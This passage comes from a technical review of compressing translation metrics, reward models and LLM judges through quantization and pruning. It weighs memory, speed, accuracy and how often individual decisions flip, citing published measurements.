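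All four methods work on a finished model. In quantization-aware training, the developer instead simulates the rounding during training, so the network learns weights that still work after rounding. Larionov and colleagues note that this gives better quality than quantizing after training but is less popular because the training takes a lot of resources. Meta used quantization-aware training for Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4, a small safety judge.

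### What calibration data does

The sample texts that GPTQ uses, called calibration data, determine X and therefore which rounding errors GPTQ reduces most. If a feature matters for judging translations but rarely appears in the calibration data, GPTQ does little to limit rounding errors in the weights that process it. Round-to-nearest, NF4 and LLM.int8() need no calibration data.

Generic text is sometimes enough to calibrate a quantized model. Larionov and colleagues calibrated xCOMET on a small sample of Wikipedia articles from the WikiText2 dataset, and the metric lost almost no accuracy even at 3 bits. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) used 128 samples from the same dataset to calibrate language models that answer medical questions. Those models lost negligible accuracy at 8 bits, but at 4 bits the loss was substantial and varied between models.

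Quantization can also cause losses when the calibration data resembles the task. Shewale and colleagues calibrated on chat responses and mathematics solutions, which are much closer to what their reward models score, and the 1-billion-parameter model still lost 4.2 points. Neither team compared different calibration sets on the same evaluator, so it is unclear how much the choice of data matters.

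Calibration data should not overlap with the test data. In *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't*, Kadvani, Faujdar and Tallam (2026) found a published 4-bit version of Google's Gemma 3 12B whose developers calibrated it on 30 samples from the philosophy test they then used to measure its accuracy.

### Results for xCOMET-XXL

The table shows how well xCOMET-XXL agrees with human ratings of news translations after quantization, its peak memory use, and the median number of translations it scores per second on a consumer GPU (RTX 3090) and a data-center GPU (A100).

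| Method | Kendall's τ | Memory | RTX 3090 | A100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.433 | 22.27 GB | 10.0 | 22.5 |
| GPTQ, 8 bits | 0.433 | 13.81 GB | 3.0 | 11.7 |
| GPTQ, 3 bits | 0.435 | 7.99 GB | 3.2 | 11.2 |
| LLM.int8(), 8 bits | 0.428 | 17.86 GB | 12.4 | 19.0 |
| QLoRA (NF4), 4 bits | 0.429 | 9.09 GB | 9.4 | 22.3 |

With 3-bit GPTQ, xCOMET-XXL uses 64% less memory and shows no meaningful change in accuracy (an increase of 0.002). The quantized model is clearly more accurate than the distilled xCOMET-lite, which has a τ of 0.388, but it needs five times as much memory. At 3 bits, its 10.7 billion weights should take only 4 GB. The other 4 GB it uses are probably activations, scales and layers that GPTQ leaves at 16 bits.

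Quantizing to 3 bits lowered quality in some tests. On the second dataset, which has no references, τ fell from 0.385 to 0.378. For the smaller xCOMET-XL, it fell from 0.421 to 0.408 on news translations. These losses are still small for 3 bits, since earlier research on language models found 4 bits to be the best compromise. Larionov and colleagues suggest that models like xCOMET, which process text but do not generate it, may have fewer extreme activations, but they did not test this.

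### Why less memory did not mean more speed

GPTQ made xCOMET-XXL about three times slower on the RTX 3090. With 3-bit GPTQ, its reference-free scoring speed fell from 24.2 to 9.2 translations per second, so filtering ten million crawled translations would take about 300 hours instead of 115.

Larionov and colleagues attribute the slowdown to unoptimized GPU software. The RTX 3090 cannot multiply 3-bit weights directly, so the software must unpack them and convert them to 16 bits before multiplying. The multiplication itself then takes as long as before. QLoRA also converts its weights but ran at almost full speed, which supports this explanation.

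Better software alone would still not have made the metric much faster. A GPU reads the weights from memory and then calculates with them, and storing the weights in fewer bits speeds up only the reading. Suppose a judge with 8 billion parameters is writing one verdict on a GPU that reads 3 terabytes per second and performs 1,000 trillion operations per second, roughly like Nvidia's H100. For every token, the GPU reads 16 GB of weights, which takes 5.3 milliseconds, and performs about 16 billion operations, which takes 0.016 milliseconds. With 4-bit weights, reading takes 1.3 milliseconds, so the judge could write almost four times as fast.

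Now suppose a reward model of the same size scores 16 responses of 500 tokens each. The GPU reads the weights once for all 8,000 tokens, which again takes 5.3 milliseconds, but the calculations take 128 milliseconds, so saving 4 milliseconds on reading leaves the total time almost unchanged. The same applies to xCOMET, because it processes whole texts in one pass and Larionov and colleagues scored as many at once as would fit in memory.

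Timings that Kadvani and colleagues collected for language models with 9 to 20 billion parameters fit this account. With one request at a time, 4-bit weights made text generation 1.35 to 2.12 times as fast as 16-bit weights. With 256 requests at once, they made Gemma 3 12B only 1.02 times as fast. A judge that serves many requests together can therefore lose the speedup too.

### Newer software and number formats

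Current software avoids much of the slowdown that Larionov and colleagues saw in 2024. A GPU program called Marlin combines the conversion and the multiplication, and its developers report speedups of up to 2.8 times for language models. In *QeRL*, reinforcement learning with 4-bit weights and a Marlin-based program ran 1.2 to 1.5 times as fast as with 16-bit weights. With NF4 it ran 0.7 to 0.9 times as fast, which the paper attributes to the table lookup. *QeRL* quantized the policy model, which spends much of its time generating text, so a reward model would probably gain less.

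To speed up a reward model, the GPU also has to multiply in fewer bits. Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, such as the H100, multiply numbers in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format, twice as fast as 16-bit numbers. In one test that Kadvani and colleagues cite, a 14-billion-parameter model processed prompts of about 30,000 tokens 1.68 times as fast with FP8 as with 16 bits, compared with 1.42 times for 4-bit weights. A reward model's work is similar to reading a long prompt, so it may see a similar gain. But the gain from FP8 can shrink as the batch grows. *AIS* (2026) reports a speedup of 2.76 times for an 8-billion-parameter language model at a batch size of 4, and 1.16 to 1.37 times at 16.

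The A100 and RTX 3090 are too old to calculate in FP8. On an A100, the serving program vLLM stores the weights in 8 bits but calculates in 16, according to *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026). FP8 therefore saves memory on these cards but does little to speed up large batches.

Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs can also multiply 4-bit floating-point numbers. Apart from the sign, each number is 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, multiplied by a scale that it shares with its neighbors. In the NVFP4 format, 16 numbers share an 8-bit scale, for an average of 4.5 bits each. In MXFP4, 32 numbers share an 8-bit scale, for an average of 4.25 bits each. The MXFP4 scale is less precise because it has to be a power of two.

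Egiazarian and colleagues used MXFP4 to run a 70-billion-parameter language model up to 2.2 times as fast as with 16 bits on a B200, a data-center GPU. Speedups from these formats also shrink less as batches grow. *KLI-Quant* (2026) tested an NVFP4-based method on an 8-billion-parameter language model and measured 1.98 times the throughput with one request and 1.65 times with 64. This test measured only speed, not whether the quantized model was still accurate.

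Accuracy is a bigger concern at 4 bits than at 8. Egiazarian and colleagues quantized both the weights and the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and language understanding. With the best method for each format, the model kept 99.7% of its average score with 8-bit integers and 99.6% with FP8. Among the 4-bit formats, it kept 96.1% with NVFP4, 94.7% with integers and 93.3% with MXFP4. In a further experiment, quantization-aware training consistently helped with MXFP4 but made little difference with NVFP4. These benchmarks test how well a model answers questions, so an evaluator could lose more or less accuracy.

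Good software can also help older cards. *Localizing and Fixing the Instability of Hadamard Rotations on 4-bit Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that image-processing networks with 4-bit weights and activations ran 1.9 to 2.2 times as fast on an RTX 3090 as 16-bit versions in Nvidia's optimized software. With 8 bits for both, the networks ran 1.5 to 1.9 times as fast, so most of the gain came from moving to 8 bits. Like xCOMET, these networks process their whole input in one pass. The 4-bit and 16-bit versions ran on different software, so the number format may not explain the whole difference in speed.

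### Measurements on reward models and judges

The most direct evidence on accuracy comes from Shewale and colleagues, who quantized the weights of six Skywork-Reward-V2 models to 4 bits and tested the quantized models on RewardBench.

| Parameters | 16 bits | NF4 | Round-to-nearest | GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 87.5 | 85.5 | 82.6 | 84.8 |
| 1 billion | 88.4 | 88.4 | 86.9 | 84.2 |
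| 1.7 billion | 92.1 | 91.1 | 88.7 | 90.6 |
| 3 billion | 93.2 | 92.3 | 92.9 | 91.9 |
| 4 billion | 94.9 | 94.5 | 94.3 | 94.3 |
| 8 billion | 95.1 | 94.9 | 94.3 | 95.0 |

Quantization lowers the accuracy of small reward models much more than that of large ones. If memory is the only limit, a large model at 4 bits is therefore better than a small one at 16. The 8-billion-parameter model needs roughly 4 GB at 4 bits and scores 94 to 95, while the 1.7-billion-parameter model needs 3.4 GB at 16 bits and scores 92.1. The larger model still does more calculations, so it will usually be slower. Quantization may also change many individual decisions even when accuracy barely changes, because new errors and new corrections cancel out.

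The default 4-bit format in the popular library bitsandbytes is FP4, which can be a poor choice. It lowered the 0.6-billion-parameter model's score by 5.5 points, while NF4 lowered it by 2.1. This FP4 is unrelated to NVFP4 and its small groups.

Judges show a similar range of losses. With NF4, two 7-billion-parameter judges each lost slightly less than a point. With round-to-nearest, one of them lost 2.4 points and the other lost none.

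There is much less evidence on speed. Shewale and colleagues' 0.6-billion-parameter reward model scored 65 comparisons per second on an H100 at both 16 and 4 bits, as expected if computation takes most of the time. They quantized only the weights, so their results do not show how FP8 or NVFP4 multiplication would affect a reward model's speed.

The best-documented speedups for reward models so far come from methods other than quantization. In *How Fast Can Reward Models Score?*, Pulipaka, Katta and Peddireddy (2026) ran all their tests at 32 bits, on a CPU and a laptop GPU. On the GPU, PyTorch's built-in compiler cut the median time per response from 57 milliseconds to 19. In a separate GPU test with batches of eight, grouping responses of similar length, as Rei and colleagues did with COMET, raised throughput from 10 responses per second to 54.

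## How quantization changes individual decisions

The 1-billion-parameter reward model that Shewale and colleagues tested scores 88.41% on RewardBench at 16 bits and 88.38% when quantized to NF4, a difference of one pair out of 2,985. But the quantized model ranks 119 pairs differently from the original. The original is right on 60 of those pairs, and the quantized model is right on the other 59.

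### Why accuracy can hide changed decisions

Accuracy reflects only the net effect of the changes, while churn counts all of them. If quantization makes w decisions worse and b decisions better out of n,

change in accuracy = (b − w) / n

churn = (b + w) / n

Quantizing the 1-billion-parameter model changes 119 of its 2,985 decisions (4.0% churn), but the model gets only one fewer right overall, a drop in accuracy of 0.03 percentage points. The quantized model may be just as good as the original, but the two are not interchangeable for individual decisions.

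Felicio (2026) notes in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* that the word "churn" comes from research on models whose predictions change after retraining. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), Dutta and colleagues measured the same thing in compressed language models and called the changed answers "flips".

Quantization can change which questions a model gets right without changing its accuracy. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the original and the quantized model both have accuracy α, the share of questions that both get right can be anything from 2α − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) to α. At 60% accuracy, this is 20% to 60%. In the worst case, only the original is right on 40% of all questions and only the quantized model is right on another 40%, so the churn, or share of outcomes that change, is 80%.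 At 88.4% accuracy, churn can still be as high as 23.2%.

In one experiment, the language model Vicuna 7B scored 52% on Winogrande, a test with two options per question, both before and after quantization to about 6 bits. The two versions were both right on only 29.4% of the questions, so 45.2% of the answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Two models guessing independently, each with 52% accuracy, would both be right on about 27% of the questions, so Vicuna was mostly guessing on this test.

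Rababah and colleagues' comparisons with the original models need some caution. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 74.1% on a set of science questions before quantization, 62.8% at 8 bits and 62.0% at 4 bits. Quantization to 8 bits rarely lowers accuracy this much, so the original may have run under different settings. They also report a flip rate of 31.8% for a case where both versions were right on 68.2% of questions, but this flip rate includes questions that both versions got wrong. The accuracies, 80.8% before quantization and 71.0% after, imply that 12.6% of outcomes went from right to wrong and 2.8% from wrong to right, for a total of 15.4%.

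*The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (Blagojevich and Sunderland, 2026) provides cleaner evidence from a larger test of decision models, which choose one option from a fixed list. Quantizing a 27-billion-parameter model to 4 bits changed 1,000 of its 31,275 answers. Of the changed answers, 436 went from right to wrong, 430 went from wrong to right, and 134 went from one wrong option to another. The model therefore got only six fewer answers right, and its accuracy fell by 0.02 percentage points.

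### Churn by model size

Shewale and colleagues measured churn in their six Skywork-Reward-V2 models and in two models from GRM, a series trained with a different recipe. The table gives the Skywork models' churn on RewardBench, in percent.

| Parameters | NF4 | FP4 | Round-to-nearest | GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 6.8 | 12.3 | 12.3 | 7.7 |
| 1 billion | 4.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 9.2 |
| 1.7 billion | 3.6 | 5.4 | 6.2 | 4.5 |
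| 3 billion | 2.4 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| 4 billion | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 8 billion | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.1 |

Churn falls steadily as models get larger, except for the 1-billion-parameter model under GPTQ. The table does not support Shewale and colleagues' claim that the choice of quantizer matters more than the choice of model. Round-to-nearest causes 1.3 to 1.8 times as much churn as NF4 on the same model, but under NF4 the smallest model has more than five times as much churn as the largest.

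Churn also varies across the benchmark. For the 1-billion-parameter model, it reaches 12 to 13% on pairs designed to mislead evaluators but stays in the low single digits on easy chat.

### A noise model of flips

Let m be the 16-bit model's margin. Quantization changes both responses' scores slightly, so the margin becomes m + ε. Shewale and colleagues treat ε as random noise that follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and that does not depend on m. If m is positive, the decision flips when ε is below −m. If m is negative, it flips when ε is above −m, which is equally likely for a margin of the same size. In both cases,

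P(flip) = Φ(−|m| / σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is below z. To find σ, a developer scores the same pairs with both versions and takes the standard deviation of the changes in margin. This requires no labels.

For the 0.6-billion-parameter model in NF4, σ is 1.31 on a combined set of RewardBench pairs and mathematics solutions. A pair with a margin of 0.3 flips with probability Φ(−0.3/1.31) = Φ(−0.23), or about 41%. A pair with a margin of 3 flips with probability Φ(−2.29), or about 1.1%.

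Shewale and colleagues call margins smaller than 2σ the "vulnerability window". For the 0.6-billion-parameter model, the window includes every margin below 2.62. Across 30 combinations of reward model and quantizer, 89 to 100% of flips were in the window.

Small models have more of their margins in the window. On the combined set in NF4, 24.9% of the 0.6-billion-parameter model's margins fall inside it, compared with 7.0% for the 8-billion-parameter model. The noise differs less, with a σ of 1.31 for the small model and 0.92 for the large one, so most of the large model's advantage comes from its wider margins. The ratio of σ to the standard deviation of the margins is 0.34 for the small model and 0.10 for the large one.

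### Where the formula fails

Shewale and colleagues estimated σ on half of the RewardBench pairs and tested the formula's predictions on the other half. The formula overestimated the number of flips in every one of the 30 combinations. For the 1-billion-parameter model in NF4, it predicted a churn of 7.3%, but the actual churn was 3.8%. The researchers do not explain the gap.

One possible cause is that quantization shrinks margins. If every margin shrank by 40%, no decision would flip, but σ would still be large because it measures every change in margin. Round-to-nearest shrinks the 0.6-billion-parameter model's margins by about 40%. However, a version of the formula that allows for shrinkage and a constant shift predicted flips better in only 17 of the 30 combinations.

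Results for other models are also mixed. Blagojevich and Sunderland report that Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama found that shrinkage predicts the flip rates of 16 models with a median error of 1.0 point. But when Khan and Tiwari (2026) compressed a 421-million-parameter decision model in *Sirius-Tiamat*, its margins shifted by a constant instead of shrinking.

A weaker statement holds whatever the noise looks like. Xiao and Cao (2026), in *When Does Low-Bit Quantization Preserve the Decisions of Vector Search?*, point out that a flip requires either a close call or a large error. For any threshold τ,

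P(flip) ≤ P(|m| ≤ τ) + P(|ε| ≥ τ)

This bound is safe but can be very loose. With τ = 2.62, the first term alone is 24.9% for the 0.6-billion-parameter reward model in NF4, although only 3.8% of its decisions on the combined set flipped. The bound relies on small margins flipping more often, and this pattern is clear in Xiao and Cao's own data from a quantized search program that compares distances between texts. When the margin was less than a quarter of the typical error, 48.6% of comparisons flipped. None of the 309 comparisons with a margin above five times the typical error did.

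The noise formula fails in the opposite direction for some judges. Shewale and colleagues tested three language models as pairwise judges. They defined a judge's margin as the difference between its raw output values for the verdicts "A" and "B", averaged over both response orders. The table gives churn on RewardBench in percent.

| Judge | NF4, predicted | NF4, actual | Round-to-nearest, predicted | Round-to-nearest, actual |
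|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.3 | 4.8 | 6.8 | 6.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 11.2 | 7.0 | 13.3 | 8.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 20.1 | 17.0 | 23.6 | 37.6 |

The prediction is furthest off for the 3-billion-parameter judge quantized with round-to-nearest. Judges sometimes flip decisions whose margins are three to five times σ, which would almost never happen if the noise were normally distributed. A developer therefore can't assume that a judge's high-margin decisions will stay the same after quantization.

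These judges also have far more churn than the 8-billion-parameter reward model. Round-to-nearest quantization changed 190 of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge's decisions, 94 for the worse and 96 for the better, so the judge's accuracy rose slightly. The judges are general chat models, while the reward models were trained specifically to compare responses, so the difference may not be due to the output format.

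### Different outputs, mostly the same answers

Whether changed decisions matter depends on how a system uses them. Shewale and colleagues tested best-of-64 selection on 1,000 mathematics problems. The 16-bit and NF4 versions of the 1-billion-parameter reward model chose from the same 64 solutions to each problem.

The two versions chose different solutions for 50.3% of the problems, but some of these disagreements involve ties. The 16-bit scores are so coarse that each problem's 64 solutions share only 32 to 39 different scores, and the top score is often tied. The program then returns the first of the tied solutions, so a tiny change in one score can change the choice. In 31.4% of the disagreements, at least one version had a tie for first place. Excluding these cases leaves disagreements on 34.5% of the problems, which is the better measure of how often the two versions' preferences differ.

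A model with 4.0% churn on RewardBench changes a third of its best-of-64 selections because the winner must still outscore 63 other responses from the same policy model, many of them correct solutions with nearly equal scores. A RewardBench decision involves only one pair, often with a clear difference in quality.

That also explains why the final answer usually stays the same. Of the changed selections, 90.7% gave the same final answer, and the answers differed on 4.5% of all problems. The published percentages imply that only the 16-bit version was right on about 14 problems, and only the NF4 version on about 6. The 16-bit version was 0.8 points more accurate, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.1 to 1.7, so the two versions may be equally accurate.

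Shewale and colleagues repeated the test with five other combinations. The table leaves ties out of the changed selections.

| Reward model and quantizer | RewardBench accuracy lost (points) | Churn (%) | Selections changed (%) | Final answers changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM 2B, NF4 | 0.60 | 2.9 | 14.6 | 2.6 |
| Skywork 1B, NF4 | 0.03 | 4.0 | 34.5 | 4.5 |
| GRM 2B, round-to-nearest | 0.84 | 5.0 | 22.1 | 4.2 |
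| Skywork 0.6B, NF4 | 2.08 | 6.8 | 47.7 | 7.1 |
| Skywork 1B, GPTQ | 4.22 | 9.2 | 42.7 | 6.6 |
| Skywork 0.6B, round-to-nearest | 4.96 | 12.3 | 65.7 | 9.6 |

Churn has a rank correlation of 0.89 with the share of changed selections, compared with 0.77 for lost accuracy. This is weak evidence that churn is the better predictor, because there are only six combinations. The difference comes entirely from the 1-billion-parameter Skywork model in NF4, which lost almost no accuracy but changed many selections.

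All of these problems have a short final answer that a program can check. Essays and chat replies have no such answer, so each changed selection gives the user a different text. Shewale and colleagues did not test whether those texts would be worse. On the mathematics problems, an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored the 16-bit version's choice higher in 49.7% of the disagreements, no better than chance.

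### Persuasive wrong answers

Churn could do more harm when some candidates are wrong but convincing. To test this, Shewale and colleagues collected 1,260 mathematics problems, each with one correct solution and three wrong ones that a 7-billion-parameter language model had written to be persuasive. The table gives the percentage of problems for which the reward model ranked a wrong solution first.

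| Reward model | 16 bits | NF4 | Round-to-nearest | GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 0.6B | 5.9 | 7.3 | 10.5 | 7.0 |
| Skywork 1B | 6.8 | 7.3 | 7.5 | 7.6 |
| Skywork 1.7B | 5.2 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 5.4 |
| Skywork 3B | 6.0 | 6.3 | 6.2 | 6.3 |
| Skywork 8B | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| GRM 2B | 16.0 | 14.4 | 16.5 | not tested |
| GRM 3B | 9.0 | 8.3 | 10.0 | not tested |

Round-to-nearest did the most damage. In the four Skywork models below 8 billion parameters, it turned 146 correct choices into wrong ones and 54 wrong choices into correct ones. Most of the net loss of 92 correct choices came from the 0.6-billion model (58) and the 1.7-billion model (23). The losses in the other two models were too small to distinguish from chance.

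NF4 made the smaller Skywork models worse, with 73 harmful changes and 35 helpful ones, but improved the GRM models, with 13 harmful and 41 helpful. With NF4, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge preferred wrong solutions more often, while the Mistral judge preferred them less often. Shewale and colleagues could not reliably predict the direction of the effect from a model's RewardBench results, so a developer has to measure it for each model.

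Harmful changes can outnumber helpful ones even if quantization does not tend to favor wrong answers. With round-to-nearest quantization, the 0.6-billion-parameter model had 2,511 comparisons in the vulnerability window, 82% of which it had originally ranked correctly. Quantization flipped 16.1% of the correct decisions, making 332 harmful changes. It flipped a larger share of the wrong decisions, 30.7%, but there were so few of them that this made only 137 helpful changes.

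Quantization had no significant effect when a stronger adversary, a 32-billion-parameter model, wrote the wrong solutions and the researchers kept only the most convincing ones. This is probably because these solutions already scored higher than the correct one at 16 bits, often by a wide margin. Quantization is therefore riskiest for wrong answers that the original reward model only narrowly rejects. A policy model trained against the quantized reward model might learn to produce such answers, but these experiments did not test that because they used fixed sets of solutions.

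### Rescoring close calls

Since flips occur mostly when scores are close, a system could score every candidate with a quantized model and send only those with close scores to a better one. Shewale and colleagues tried this with best-of-32. A 0.6-billion-parameter reward model, quantized with round-to-nearest, scored all 32 solutions. The 8-billion-parameter model at 16 bits then rescored the top-scoring solution and every solution within 0.5σ of it.

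The small model alone selected a correct solution for 80.03% of the problems, and the 8-billion-parameter model alone for 81.77%. The combination reached 81.49%, which recovers 84% of the gap, while rescoring about a quarter of the solutions competing with the small model's top choice. On an H100, the small model scores about five times as many solutions per second as the large one. If the large model takes 1 unit of GPU time per solution, it takes 32 units to score all 32 solutions. The combination takes about 6.4 units for the first pass and 8.8 for the rescoring. The saving of about 52% is an estimate, because Shewale and colleagues did not time the whole system.

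But σ is unnecessary. A plain top-k rule, which rescores the k highest-scoring solutions to every problem, was 0.35 points more accurate for the same amount of rescoring. Both rules start at the top of the same ranking and differ only in how far down they go. The σ rule rescores more solutions when many scores are close to the highest, which may be wasted work when most of those solutions are correct.

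Quantizing the small model may also be unnecessary. At 16 bits, the 0.6-billion-parameter model runs as fast on an H100 as the quantized version, and it selected a correct solution for 81.02% of the problems without any rescoring. Quantization lowered that figure by 0.99 points and saved only memory. Rescoring the quantized model's close calls with the 16-bit version recovered 0.79 points.

Shewale and colleagues also tried to reduce the noise directly by adjusting the quantization scales to bring the margins closer to the 16-bit ones. This lowered σ by 11 to 19% for round-to-nearest but did not help with GPTQ.

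Another possible signal for rescoring is disagreement between two quantized copies of the same model. Khan and T (2026) tested this in *One Model, Two Precisions*, using a 0.6-billion-parameter language model on multiple-choice questions. They measured how well a signal separates wrong answers from right ones on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Disagreement with a lower-precision copy scored 0.684, while uncertainty in the first copy's own probabilities scored 0.682 and requires no extra computation.

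### What to measure before using a quantized evaluator

The most direct check is to run both versions on a sample of the comparisons the evaluator will make in use and count the decisions that change. In tests by Shewale and colleagues, churn on 200 RewardBench pairs differed from churn on the remaining pairs by an average of 1.0 percentage point. The noise formula, with σ estimated from the same 200 pairs, was off by 2.35 points.

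The sample has to resemble the real inputs. When Shewale and colleagues used churn on RewardBench to predict churn on the persuasive wrong answers, the average error was 3.4 points. The noise formula had an error of 0.6 points because it takes the new margins into account. A developer who has 16-bit scores for new data but no quantized scores could therefore use the formula to get a rough estimate of churn.

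Khan and Tiwari found an even larger difference between kinds of input. Quantizing their decision model to 4 bits changed 4.3% of its decisions on data similar to its training data, but 21.4% on public benchmark questions in an unfamiliar format. The model was close to guessing on those questions, so most of its margins were probably small.

A model's decisions can change even without quantization. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that a language model's 16-bit outputs can vary with the type of GPU, the number of GPUs and the batch size, even when the model always picks the most likely token. Blagojevich and Sunderland measured this effect in two decision models with 9 and 27 billion parameters. Restarting the server, changing the serving software, changing the batch size or using a different GPU routine changed at most 0.92%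 of 2,400 decisions. Quantization to 8 bits changed 0.9 to 2.1%, and to 4 bits, 3.5 to 5.8%.

The churn of 1.1 to 1.6% in the 8-billion-parameter reward model is not far above 0.92%, so causes like these could account for part of it. Blagojevich and Sunderland recommend running both versions on the same serving software and restarting the quantized version more than once to measure how much its decisions vary. Verdicts can vary much more between runs when a judge samples them at random. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that a majority vote needed 11 trials on average to have a 95% probability of matching the verdict of 50 trials.

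Developers of quantized language models often publish a measure of how far the output probabilities moved, which can give a rough idea of churn. Felicio studied 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 language models and measured this movement as total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. The share of tokens whose most likely choice changed was typically about equal to the average total variation, so an average of 0.04 would mean that about 4% of token choices changed.

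Such measures do not show whether the changes are for better or worse. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 quantized versions of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model that all stayed close to the original. KL divergence from the original had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the number of test outcomes that changed, but zero with the versions' test scores. To find out whether quantization made the decisions better or worse, a developer needs to label only the decisions that changed. In best-of-N, comparing the final answers is also useful, because the selected text can change several times as often as the answer.

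## Pruning, and combining the three methods

Unlike quantization, pruning removes weights altogether, and whether this makes an evaluator faster depends on which weights the developer removes.

### What a developer can remove

Unstructured pruning sets individual weights anywhere in the network to zero. A GPU multiplies large blocks of numbers at once, and multiplying by zero takes as long as multiplying by any other number, so a model with half its weights at zero usually runs no faster. Larionov and colleagues note that unstructured pruning can help on a CPU but is rarely practical on a GPU.

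Semi-structured pruning places the zeros in a fixed pattern. In a 2:4 pattern, two of every four neighboring weights are zero, and in a 4:8 pattern, four of every eight. Both patterns remove half the weights, but 4:8 allows 70 ways to choose four weights out of eight, compared with 36 for 2:4, which must take two from each half. An A100 has circuits that can skip the zeros in a 2:4 pattern if the software stores the weights in a matching compressed form.

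Structured pruning removes whole neurons, attention heads or layers, leaving an ordinary, smaller network that needs no special software. Removing layers has the most predictable effect on speed because a GPU runs them one after another. Cutting a model from 48 layers to 40 should make it about 48/40 = 1.2 times as fast.

A judge also has an output layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary for each token the judge writes. The Llama 3 vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, but a judge that writes only "safe" or "unsafe" and a category number needs very few of them. Removing the rest from the output layer mainly saves memory. It saves little computation, because the judge writes only a few tokens per verdict. This doesn't help a reward model, whose output layer already produces a single number.

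### How to choose what to remove

Magnitude pruning removes the weights closest to zero. A method called Wanda also considers how large each weight's input usually is. For the weight W_ij that connects input j to output i,

magnitude score = |W_ij|

Wanda score = |W_ij| × ‖X_j‖

where ‖X_j‖ is the typical size of input j on some sample texts. The weights with the lowest scores become zero. Suppose a neuron has the four weights below, and the developer wants a 2:4 pattern.

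| Weight | Typical input | Wanda score | Contribution to the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.1 | 8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The full output is 0.99. Magnitude pruning keeps the weights 0.9 and −0.5, which gives an output of −0.41 and an error of 1.40. Wanda keeps 0.3 and 0.1, which gives an output of 1.40 and a smaller error of 0.41.

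For whole layers, a common criterion is the cosine similarity between the vectors that enter a layer and the vectors that leave it, averaged over many tokens:

similarity = average of (x_in · x_out) / (‖x_in‖ ‖x_out‖)

A layer that turns (3, 4) into (4, 3) has a cosine similarity of 24/25 = 0.96 between its input and output, and one that turns (3, 4) into (5, 0) has a similarity of 15/25 = 0.6. Removing a layer passes its input on unchanged, so removing the first layer should do less harm. Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4*, use this criterion but write that blocks with *low* similarity make small updates and can be cut. That is backwards, and probably a slip in the text, because a model without the layers that change their input most would be unlikely to work as well as theirs does.

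Cosine similarity does not depend on a vector's length, so a layer that doubles every vector would look dispensable. More generally, none of these criteria measures the effect of pruning on an evaluator's margins.

### Pruning xCOMET

Larionov and colleagues chose layers by position instead of similarity. To remove eight of xCOMET-XXL's 48 layers, they took out layers 40 to 47 and kept the last one. Few later layers depend on a deep layer, but the last layer prepares the output for the rest of the model. They then retrained a small set of parameters, mainly biases, normalization and the output layers, in one pass over human ratings from WMT. They also tried 4:8 patterns without retraining.

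The table shows Kendall's τ on news translations with references and on a second dataset without references. It then lists memory use and median translations per second with references.

| Removed | τ, with references | τ, without | Memory | RTX 3090 | A100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.433 | 0.385 | 22.27 GB | 10.0 | 22.5 |
| 8 layers | 0.417 | 0.381 | 19.39 GB | 12.2 | 26.8 |
| 16 layers | 0.398 | 0.360 | 15.91 GB | 15.3 | 33.3 |
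| Half of all weights, magnitude 4:8 | 0.418 | 0.340 | 22.82 GB | out of memory | 29.4 |
| Half of all weights, Wanda 4:8 | 0.408 | 0.340 | 22.88 GB | out of memory | 29.5 |

Removing 8 layers makes the model 1.2 times as fast, and removing 16 makes it 1.5 times as fast, almost exactly as the layer counts predict. The losses in accuracy may be somewhat larger than the table shows, because the results that Larionov and colleagues list by language average 0.406 with 8 layers removed and 0.390 with 16. The losses also varied by language pair, and removing 8 layers slightly improved results for Chinese to English.

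The 4:8 pattern with magnitude pruning does as well as removing eight layers when references are available, but much worse without them, so Larionov and colleagues' advice to try it warrants some caution. Some retraining might have helped. Wanda did no better than the simpler magnitude rule, perhaps because its sample texts were English Wikipedia articles, whereas xCOMET scores translations in several languages.

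The speedup from the 4:8 patterns is also puzzling, and Larionov and colleagues do not explain it. The software stored the removed weights as ordinary zeros, so memory use did not fall, and a GPU should take as long to multiply by zeros as by other weights.

Few users would have a reason to choose a pruned xCOMET-XXL. The smaller, unpruned xCOMET-XL has a τ of 0.421 on the news translations, uses 7.76 GB and scores 30.5 translations per second on the RTX 3090. It beats both layer-pruned versions on all three measures, although without references its τ of 0.378 is slightly below the 0.381 of the version that lost eight layers. The distilled xCOMET-lite has a τ 0.010 lower than the version that lost 16 layers but is almost ten times as fast. Layer pruning makes more sense when an evaluator has no smaller version and the developer lacks the resources to label millions of texts for distillation.

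### Compressing a distilled metric again

Larionov and colleagues also quantized and pruned xCOMET-lite, which has 12 layers.

| Change to xCOMET-lite | τ, with references | τ, without |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.388 | 0.363 |
| 8 bits, LLM.int8() | 0.369 | 0.355 |
| 4 bits, NF4 | 0.379 | 0.345 |
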